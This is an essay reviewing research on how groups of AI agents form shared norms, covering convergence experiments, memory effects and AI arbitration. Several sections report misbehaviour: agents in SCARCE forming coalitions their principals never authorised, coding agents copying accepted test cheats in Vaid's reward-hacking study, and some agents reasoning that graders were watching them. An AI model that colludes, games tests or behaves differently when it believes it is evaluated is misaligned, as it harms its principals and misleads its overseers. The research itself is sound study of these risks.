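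Ellickson hypothesised that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise their total welfare in everyday dealings with one another. He called a group close-knit when power is spread widely among its members and they can easily learn how others have behaved. Members also expect to deal with one another again, so someone who loses from a norm now may gain from it later.

Ellickson also used the history of whaling. Where crews hunted slow right whales, a ship generally owned a whale only while it was attached to the ship's line. Staying attached to a sperm whale was more dangerous, and the first crew to harpoon one could usually keep its claim as long as the crew continued the chase. Each norm seems well suited to its whale. But Ellickson worked backwards from norms that had survived, and a clever observer can often find a purpose for a surviving norm, just as legal scholars can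 for a surviving doctrine.

The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996) that even close-knit groups can keep bad norms. Members may not know which norm would be best, and they may act strategically instead of for the group. Norms also tend to lag behind changing circumstances because nobody has the authority to replace them. In the game with ordinary orders, a bad norm can persist without ignorance or ill will, because every trader would prefer the other custom but the first to try it would probably get nothing.

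The two views differ mainly over how easily a group can change its norms. Ranchers who have known each other for twenty years can discuss a bad norm and agree to change it. Illinois farmers could presumably do the same, yet their shares stayed close to the local custom. AI agents could share information much more easily than ranchers or farmers, and two agents that found a better clause might announce it to the whole market. But agents may deal with each other only once, and a few companies control the models behind them, so they would meet only part of Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group.

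Ellickson's claim also covers only the welfare of the group's own members. The whalers' norms reduced fights over whales but didn't stop crews from overhunting. Buyers' and sellers' agents could likewise settle on the clause that is cheapest for their principals, even if it exposes households along the delivery route to fumes.

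## What norms do groups of AI agents form?

The theories of custom describe traders who follow simple rules, such as choosing the best reply to a few past deals. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of language models into similar situations and found that they readily settle on shared norms. It is harder to tell whether these norms are good, because in many of the experiments no norm is better than another, or nobody measured the norms' downsides.

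### Five agents and one machine

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents compete for time on one shared machine. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. Agents could compile, run and test code only on the shared machine. Each had a private deadline, usually 25 minutes away, and 1,000 credits to bid with.

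Before each turn on the machine, the agents announced which place in the queue they wanted, how long they needed and what they would pay. They could then message one another privately, and each submitted a ballot ranking everybody. A scheduler used the ballots to set the queue. The agents did up to four such tasks in a row. Kumar and colleagues told them to treat bids as the main basis for the order and let them decide any other rules. The study covered eight models and more than 1,500 agent histories, which three AI judges sorted into 21 kinds of behaviour.

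Some of the results, as percentages of negotiation rounds in the first task, were:

| Model | Traded favours over time | Formed coalitions | Favoured coalition partners over others | Made or cited rules | Put the shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 0 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 50 |
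| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The recent large models built up relationships and precedents, while the older and smaller ones mostly relied on standard scheduling rules. For example, one agent proposed settling ties by task number, lowest first, and another later applied this as "the board's established tie-break". One agent kept a promise to its own disadvantage, explaining that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another, with a higher bid, gave up first place to an agent closer to its deadline, citing a principle it had followed before.

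When GLM-5.3 agents could remember earlier rounds, they traded favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent. Without that memory, they did neither. Many of the relationships broke down late in a run, when the agents went back to outbidding one another.

Rules became more common when haggling took a lot of effort. When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of responses that made or cited a rule rose from 33 per cent in the first task to 73 per cent in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48 to 37 per cent. Kumar and colleagues think the agents learned that constant revision gained them little. This fits Krier's prediction that agents will settle on stable terms to avoid the effort of renegotiating.

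### Did the rules help anyone?

Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these institutions help or harm the group. To find out, they would have to compare missed deadlines, task progress and each agent's share of machine time with those under a central scheduler. No agent finished its program in the first task, so any comparison of work done for that task would have to use partial progress.

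Putting the shortest job first reduces the average wait. If one job takes 1 minute and another takes 9, the average wait is half a minute with the short job first and 4.5 minutes with the long one first. This is a standard result in computer science and presumably in the agents' training data, so they didn't have to discover it by trial and error. That is an advantage over judges and merchants, who often had no textbook to consult. But the rule also rewards agents that understate how long they need.

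Coalitions are more worrying. If two of the five agents agree to take turns in first place and can sustain the arrangement, each gets it half the time instead of a fifth, and the other three never do. Kumar and colleagues compare this to bid rotation, in which colluding companies take turns winning auctions. The agents' principals hadn't authorised these arrangements. If only the strongest models can form coalitions, people with cheaper agents may also be shut out, which would add to the price disadvantage that Anthropic measured in Project Deal. Nobody has yet tested this in *SCARCE* with different models in the same group.

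Extra money gave a lasting advantage with some models but not others. Kumar and colleagues gave one agent 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two thirds of its budget left. Once it had less than a third left, it won 11 per cent, below the 20 per cent of an even split. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the richer agent won 84 per cent of rounds at first and still won 53 per cent when its budget was nearly gone. Who benefits therefore depends on the agents' spending habits as well as their wealth.

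### Why one letter beats another

The naming game is a much simpler experiment, so it is easier to see where a norm comes from. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 agents running on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

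With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter. Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although every letter was worth the same. This happened even with models that showed no preference on their first move.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 agents came to favour M when the only choices were Q and M. An agent with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After a match, agents nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch, they nearly always switched to their partner's. The bias appeared after two mismatches in a row, when agents switched to M 85 per cent of the time if their latest partner had said M, but to Q only 45 per cent of the time if that partner had said Q. By their third meeting, agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the time. They then met M more often,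 which increased its lead.

A developer who tested a single agent for a preference between the letters would have missed this bias. The same could happen with contract terms. If a model reacts slightly differently to two clauses on late delivery, the clause that leaves the loss with the buyer could become the custom regardless of who can prevent the loss more cheaply.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether stubborn agents could change a group's established letter by always using the other one. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to convert everyone else. The favoured letter was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the other letter abandoned it even without stubborn agents.

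### Larger groups, networks and longer memories

Group size can change which convention wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can strengthen a preference that single agents already have, override it or create a new one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that this work also showed that, above a certain size, all groups that reach agreement choose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

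Early luck can decide which rule wins in the copying processes described earlier, but not in these large groups, where the model's bias determines the result. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) suggests that the majority's influence can also grow relative to this bias. In its tests of groups of 20 to 500 agents that exchanged opinions, the majority's pull stayed about the same or became stronger in larger groups, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. A large group might therefore keep an opinion that its members wouldn't have chosen alone.

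In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how agreement among agents depends on which agents can interact. They used records of how four models respond to each possible interaction history to simulate up to 100,000 agents. With three of the models, groups agreed fastest when any agent could interact with any other. When each agent had only four fixed partners, agreement took up to twelve times as long.

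Fully connected groups were usually harder to convert afterwards. With Phi-4, for example, randomly placed stubborn agents had to make up about 29 per cent of a fully connected group to overturn the favoured word, but only 13 per cent of a sparse one. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern for favoured words. For most of the models, this is another reason to expect early customs in an open marketplace to last.

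The position of the stubborn agents mattered even more. Passaro and colleagues built a network in which a few agents had many partners and most had few. The median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 35 per cent when they held the worst-connected ones. Similarly, a large retailer that deals with everyone would be much more likely to change a custom than a single customer would.

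More memory can make agreement harder. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with 16 agents, each with three neighbours. In loosely knit networks, agents that remembered only two meetings matched 99.6 per cent of the time by the end, while those that remembered ten matched 85.2 per cent of the time, because they could still see old, conflicting choices. In networks with tight clusters, agents with long memories settled on a letter quickly, but different clusters often kept different letters.

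They also compared the agents' choices with two theories of learning. In one, an agent predicts its partner's choice from recent meetings and picks the best reply. In the other, it repeats whatever has worked well for it. The first theory fitted better. It is close to Young's assumption about how traders choose, so his model may describe language models reasonably well in this respect.

### When one norm is better than another

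The naming game can't show whether agents find good norms, because all the letters are equally good. In a donor game, by contrast, the recipient gains more from a gift than the giver loses, so a group does best if everyone is generous. Anagnou and Salge describe a version by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of twelve agents, all running on the same model, played for several generations. After each game, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies.

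Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and GPT-4o agents both kept the strategies that had scored best, which is similar to learning from a record of past deals. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among the Claude agents and fell among the GPT-4o agents, so learning from success wasn't enough to produce an efficient norm.

A norm can also be good for the agents that follow it and bad for everyone else. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Calvano and co-authors with simple pricing algorithms, not language models. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. This norm was stable, but customers paid higher prices because of it.

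### How cheating spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents pick up bad practices from one another. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. He forbade tricks such as returning the expected answer to a particular test, and told the agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. Using such a trick to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

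Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Others worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked accepted or rejected. Of these, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The word "accepted" had much the same effect as a favourable ruling. When the record was empty, so that agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated if their instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

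Overruling the precedent only partly stopped agents from following it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that the record not only suggested that cheating was allowed but also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

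Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating, but only if they objected early. After a teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was already recorded as acceptable.

Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, without any labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds.

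The habit didn't always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 per cent against 32. The bad example seems to have mattered most while agents could still see it, which is a concern for any system that keeps old cases permanently visible.

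Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Bargaining may work differently, but agents face a similar temptation to cheat. An agent that sees an arbitrator accept a misleading delivery report may learn that such reports are acceptable, and the buyers who would object may not be in the conversation.

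### Is it a norm if everyone just does the same thing?

When a group has a norm, its members expect one another to follow it, so matching behaviour alone doesn't show that a norm exists. Animals in a dry region may all drink at the only pool without a norm. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests: behaviour should become more uniform over time, this change should depend on how the agents reward or punish one another, now or in the past, and similar groups should be able to settle on different rules.

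By these tests, small groups in the naming game form a norm. A large group that can reach only one result doesn't, because the agents' shared bias determines that result. The difference affects how a custom can be changed. If agents leave late-delivery losses with buyers because other agents would refuse any other terms, traders could change the custom by agreeing on a better one. If they do it because their model is biased toward those terms, somebody has to change the model or its instructions.

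Anagnou and Salge also object that in most of these experiments, the researchers tell the agents what to care about. A naming-game agent tries to score points because the researchers prompt it to. A company might instead tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal", while the agent's training also makes it want to help the supplier's agent. A game with fixed scoring can't show which of these goals would shape the norms between the two agents.

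Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to measure expectations directly. Twelve agents, in groups of four, each received 10 units per round and decided how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group. Each contributed unit returned 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the giver, so the group gained most when everyone contributed, while each agent gained more by keeping its own units. After each round, every agent privately reported how much it thought others typically contributed and how much it thought they ought to contribute.

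The agents came to agree on how others typically behaved and, less closely, on how agents should behave. In groups that could talk, the standard deviation of their estimates of typical behaviour fell from 0.85 units to 0.10 over 20 rounds, and that of their views on proper behaviour fell from 1.01 to 0.32. Agents that gave less than they thought right tended to give more in the next round, except those running on GPT-4o-mini, which showed almost no such effect. This is better evidence of a norm than matching contributions alone.

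However, asking the questions changed the agents' behaviour. Agents saw their own earlier answers before choosing again, and this raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. Neither talking nor choosing partners had such a consistent effect. An operator might be able to encourage better conduct by asking such questions, but their effect makes it harder to know which norms agents would form without them.

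### Are the agents repeating a textbook?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise another doubt about the naming game. They showed its rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most answers identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. The agents may therefore have agreed on a letter because their training data described players in such games doing so.

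Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models thought they were playing against one opponent. If each agent had simply kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Agents following a script would also have ignored the stubborn minorities. The reply is most convincing on the collective bias, because no textbook contains a rule that M should beat Q. But knowledge of such games could still have made agreement easier.

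The problem extends beyond one game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. Six recent models identified what the experiment was about in 65.2 per cent of cases. The models also classified 50.6 per cent of the prompts as steering agents toward the result, although they agreed only moderately with human reviewers. In one study of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. After the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

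The audit concentrates on studies that make claims about human society. Recognising a textbook game matters less when the aim is to predict what AI agents will do, since agents in real markets will have been trained on the same textbooks. But a study can mislead if agents behave differently because they think they are being tested. In *SCARCE*, some GLM-5.3 agents that had run out of time reasoned that graders were probably checking whether they would ask for time they couldn't use. They might be less careful about such requests with a real supplier.

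### What shared training does to the theory

Young's theory relies on occasional, mostly independent errors to end bad customs. Agents that share a model may make too few such errors, and the errors they do make may favour one custom over another.

The naming game gives some direct evidence. Llama 3.1 agents that had matched on M in their first two meetings tried Q next 0.1 per cent of the time, while those that had matched twice on Q tried M 1.1 per cent of the time. Both rates are low, but the second is eleven times the first, even though matching on either letter earns the same reward.

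A difference this large could outweigh an advantage. In the earlier example with nine deals in each sample, the better lateness clause prevailed because dislodging it took five errors, while dislodging the worse clause took four. Suppose that agents stray from the better clause 1.1 per cent of the time and from the worse one 0.1 per cent of the time. A sample with enough errors to dislodge the better clause is then roughly 150 times as likely as one with enough errors to dislodge the worse clause. The worse clause would prevail most of the time, even though both sides earn less under it.

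Using models from several companies may add less variety than it seems to. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 histories from games between Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, from a period when the groups were still far from agreement, and asked two other models what they would choose. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Gemini's choice 95 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini matched it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random choices.

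However, models can agree without sharing an error. If an agent's last three partners all chose P, any sensible player would choose P too. A better test would use cases with a known right answer and count how often different models give the same wrong one. In other experiments, the models differed sharply. Some formed coalitions in *SCARCE* while others never did, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty tests that GPT-5.6 Luna usually cheated on.

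In Vaid's experiments, agents on the same model often behaved almost identically. After one cheat was accepted, 96 per cent of Luna agents cheated, while none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents did. If agents responded as uniformly to an unfair ruling, its effect would depend heavily on which model most of the market used. Uniformity would also make a known mistake easier to correct, since the provider could change the behaviour of every agent on that model with one update.

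## Do AI agents learn the right lesson from recorded cases?

A recorded case contains facts and an outcome. In the late-delivery ruling, the facts are that the parts came late and the contract had no clause on lateness, and the outcome is that the buyer bore the loss. If an agent just copies the outcome, it will repeat a bad ruling. It may notice that its own case is different if it compares the facts.

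### Three past cases and a close decision

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate these influences. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests under them. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. For each request, they wrote near-copies, some with facts that clearly called for approval and some with facts that clearly called for denial. The model then decided the request given the policy and three of these "past cases". The researchers could change the recorded outcomes without changing the facts.

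In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but not minor inconveniences. With no past cases to refer to, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six tries. When it was given three weak past claims marked "deny", such as a complaint about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, it never approved the refund. When the same three claims were marked "approve", it approved the refund every time.

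Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Recorded outcome of the three past cases | Past claims were strong | Past claims were weak |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No outcome given | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points on average, and the effect was positive under every policy. In a separate run, warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect was 39.0 points without a warning, 21.8 when the instructions said that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria, and 29.1 when they told the model not to rely on past decisions at all.

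An effect of this size would spread an early error but wouldn't necessarily make it permanent. Suppose the first batch of past cases all wrongly ended in "deny", and each batch of decisions becomes the past cases for the next. If the effect is proportional to the share of wrong outcomes, 39 per cent of the original distortion remains after one round, 15 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. In the copying process described earlier, where each arbitrator repeated a random past ruling, the distortion didn't fade.

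Errors would fade more slowly if a search engine picked the most similar cases. When a keyword search chose three cases from a store of 780, it nearly always found near-copies of the request itself, and the effect of the outcomes rose to 71 points. At that strength, 36 per cent of the distortion would remain after three rounds. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 6.3 points, which could be chance. Copying is therefore most likely where deals closely resemble one another, as when thousands of traders use the same standard contract.

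### The models that ignored the outcomes

Six other models decided the same requests. The first column of figures below gives the percentage-point change in approvals when the recorded outcomes changed from "deny" to "approve". The second gives the change when strong past claims replaced weak ones in a record without outcomes.

| Model | Effect of the outcomes | Effect of the facts |
|---|---|---|
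| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

The recorded outcomes had no detectable average effect on Terra, Sol or Opus. With a second set of near-copies, which changed only the fact in dispute, Sol moved 7.9 points away from the recorded outcomes. A bad early ruling should therefore spread much less in a market that runs on Opus or Sol. But an average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. With the second set, "approve" outcomes made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

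Strong past claims made every model stricter, the opposite of what a designer might expect, though for DeepSeek this was clear only with the first set of near-copies. For the six Claude and GPT models, the drop ranged from 13 to 41 points across both sets. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with a flat that has no running water. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were inferring from strong claims what a weaker one lacks, or whether strong claims raised the standard the models applied.

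This resembles how a judge distinguishes a precedent, except that the model may react to a difference that the policy treats as irrelevant. It also means that an operator can't make old cases harmless by deleting their outcomes. Even models that don't copy errors can be influenced by which cases they see. For example, if filing fees keep small complaints out of the record, an agent might dismiss a $5 shortfall because it looks minor next to a series of ruined orders.

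Even correctly marked past cases can make a good model's judgments worse. Three people who had no part in writing the requests judged 40 of them from the written policy alone. Without past cases, Sol agreed with their consensus 94.9 per cent of the time. When the search supplied correctly marked cases, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7. The policy didn't directly settle most of these requests, so disagreeing with the three people isn't always a mistake. The test also used invented near-copies of requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, and past cases may have less effect on judgments of ordinary requests.

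### When an agent learns from its own mistakes

In Yao's experiment, no decisions were added to the record. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that stored their own work and later used it as examples. They found that the more a new task resembled a remembered one, the more the agent's output resembled the remembered output ("experience-following"). If the remembered output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error and store it again ("error propagation").

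They tested three agents, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Their success rates depended on what they stored:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
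| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an AI evaluator approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored everything did worse than one that learned nothing. To see how much of the harm came from bad examples, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same remembered tasks but replaced its answers with correct ones. The gap between the two versions grew over time, both when the agent stored everything and when an AI evaluator chose what to keep.

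Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results helped only when the evaluator was reliable. When results were checked against correct answers, deletion raised the network agent's success from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. When the AI evaluator judged them instead, deletion lowered success from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, partly because the evaluator removed good examples.

Bargaining rarely has a known right answer. An evaluator can check whether the parts arrived on time more easily than whether the buyer *should* have borne the loss. If the evaluator has learned the same custom as the agents, it will approve the deals that follow the custom and delete the ones that might have been evidence against it.

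### How a deleted rule can come back

An operator can delete a bad distilled rule, but the deals that agents made under it stay in the record. In the late-delivery example, those deals show buyers stocking spare parts and sellers using the ordinary carrier. A new agent that reads them could easily write the same rule again, because the old rule shaped the actions that the agent now uses as evidence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

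Their remedy is to keep the records and discard the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves past attempts and their results, writes fresh guidance if that seems useful, and throws the guidance away afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested this on household chores in a text-based world, online shopping and school science experiments, with three models and ten rounds of learning. The average success rates were:

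| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Past attempts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Past attempts only | 53.5% |
| Past attempts and distilled rules | 49.3% |
| Distilled rules only | 49.0% |

Discarding the temporary guidance worked better than storing it for later tasks in all four settings tested. The largest difference was for Llama 4 Scout on household chores, where success was 54.7 per cent with discarding and 26.7 per cent with storing. The other differences ranged from 3.3 to 12.3 points.

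This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but weaker evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules. Wang and colleagues traced which rules had influenced the attempts behind each new rule. They called a rule suspect if agents did worse when they retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a good rule could also be labeled suspect if agents mostly retrieved it for hard tasks, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that one bad rule caused the next.

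A smaller test measured the immediate effect of wrong rules. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23 per cent of the time with no rules, 40 per cent with correct rules and 20 per cent with deliberately wrong ones. With wrong rules, it completed only about one task fewer than with none, a much smaller change than the gain from correct rules. The test didn't let errors build up over several rounds.

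Discarding rules causes a problem for norms that it doesn't cause for household chores. Traders can plan around a published rule that sellers pay for late deliveries. If every agent works out its own temporary rule from the record, two agents may reach different conclusions about the same contract, and neither principal can look up the answer in advance.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

An alternative is to store rules only after they pass a test. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats each lesson as a hypothesis with a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. In one of the paper's examples, if a flight-booking task gives an origin, a destination and dates for a round trip, the agent should select "round trip" and fill in both dates before it searches.

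The system adopts the lesson temporarily and tries it on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to expose its limits and 16 that the agent already handles well. By default, it stores the lesson only if all three of these hold:

- The average score on the first group rises by at least 3 points.
- The lesson fails on no more than 5 per cent of the second group.
- The average loss on the third group is no more than 1 point.

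If a useful lesson fails only in cases that a narrower condition would exclude, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons and rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first group. Those 101 lessons failed 22.8 per cent of the tests of their limits, compared with 1.3 per cent for the stored ones. An agent that tested lessons only for usefulness would have kept both sets. When Tang and colleagues removed the tests of limits, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6 to 10.6 per cent.

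In a preliminary study, broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on tasks that merely looked similar and on tasks the agent had already mastered. The remote deliveries show why. Leaving the loss with the buyer saves 3 on each of the 10 remote deals, so the lesson "the buyer bears the loss on remote deliveries" gains 30. If the agent drops the last three words, the lesson still gains 30 on the remote deals but loses 3 on each of the 90 ordinary ones, or 270 in all. Both versions look equally good in the dispute that inspired them, because it was about a remote delivery.

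A broad rule also affects more of the record that later agents read, because it applies to more deals and the people making them follow it. If ordinary sellers stop booking the better carrier, the record no longer shows how cheaply they could have prevented the loss.

Narrowing such a lesson can save the useful part. Without that step, success on web tasks fell from 39.8 to 37.1 per cent, and completion of app tasks fell from 78.8 to 75.4 per cent. But a rule can also be too narrow. A rule about one carrier's deliveries to one island may be accurate but almost never apply.

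The tests can't guarantee that a lesson is safe. A lesson that fails 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 19 per cent chance of passing all of 16 independent tests. Tang and colleagues also relied on tasks that software could check, such as whether a database contained the right booking. When they used an AI judge instead, success on web tasks fell to 36.7 per cent. A test of a bargaining rule would also have to measure how the rule affects both sides, or it would pass rules that exploit one of them.

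### An arbitrator that always follows the law

AI may also decide the disputes that enter the record. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges gave precedent little weight and were more lenient toward a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done.

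The second study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. It repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger's pain and suffering came to $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped recovery at $250,000. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened. Others applied South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

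GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but older models' scores varied widely. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always chose the state where both people lived, whichever law applied. That choice was always right under South Dakota's standard and always wrong under Wyoming's rule.

The judges' departures showed some pattern. The law called for the cap in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. They also avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors, since the standard lists several factors and allows exceptions.

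### Predictable decisions or a chance of change?

There is a good case for an arbitrator like GPT-5 because traders can rely on its rulings, and even a bad rule can cost them less than an uncertain one if everyone knows it. An arbitrator that ignores sympathy also can't favor the side with the more sympathetic story, and traders can ask the same model how it would probably rule before they sign a contract.

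In the theory of selective litigation, however, rules improve only if deciders sometimes depart from precedent. An arbitrator that always follows the existing rule preserves bad rules as well as good ones. In the two-rule model, even deciders who toss a coin make the good rule more common, provided that people challenge the bad one more often. Judges who follow the law 52 per cent of the time are therefore much closer than GPT-5 to the deciders the theory requires.

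People would also stop bringing challenges. In the late-delivery example, the buyer and seller had an even chance of changing the bad rule, and they went to court if a trial cost each of them less than 75. If the arbitrator instead departs from precedent 1.5 per cent of the time, a trial is worthwhile only if it costs each side less than 2.25. That rate is about the highest reasonably consistent with no departures in 200 runs. Cheap AI arbitration might cost less than 2.25, but buyers would have to lose many cases before one of them changed the rule.

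The history of the Kansas cap shows how strict rule-following can keep a rule from being reconsidered. In 2019, after the experiment with the human judges, the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down as unconstitutional. Supreme courts in 14 states have rejected such caps. If every judge had applied the cap without question, it would still be in force. Whether that would be worse depends on the standard, since removing a cap may be fairer to victims without being efficient.

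GPT-5's perfect score is limited evidence, because the model played a trial judge, who has no authority to overrule a state's law, and nobody asked it whether the law was good. A model explicitly given the power to overrule might use it, although Posner and Saran changed GPT-4o's instructions and still could not make it decide like the human judges. A model that follows the law can also distinguish cases, as GPT-5 did in one opinion when it set aside a case the defendant had cited as "distinguishable and not controlling". The law could therefore still become more precise under such an arbitrator, but in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, judges refine a precedent because they disagree with it.

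GPT-5's record also doesn't show that models are steady when the law is unclear. The written policies in Yao's experiment didn't settle most requests, and on those requests three past cases could completely change a model's answer.

### Settling an unclear term too soon

Contracts often use vague words on purpose. With a term like "prompt delivery", the parties can sign without agreeing on a number of days, and later arbitrators can adjust the meaning to the trade. Interpretive lock-in occurs when a model commits to one reading of an unclear term early and then treats it as settled. Tang and colleagues cite evidence of this in code generation, where programs passed their tests but missed the intended meaning.

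The South Dakota cases suggest how this could happen in law. Human judges disagreed about which state had the most significant relationship to the accident, but GPT-5 chose the state where both people lived in all 100 runs under that standard. That may well be the best reading, but if every arbitrator ran on GPT-5, nobody could learn from its rulings how another reading worked in practice.

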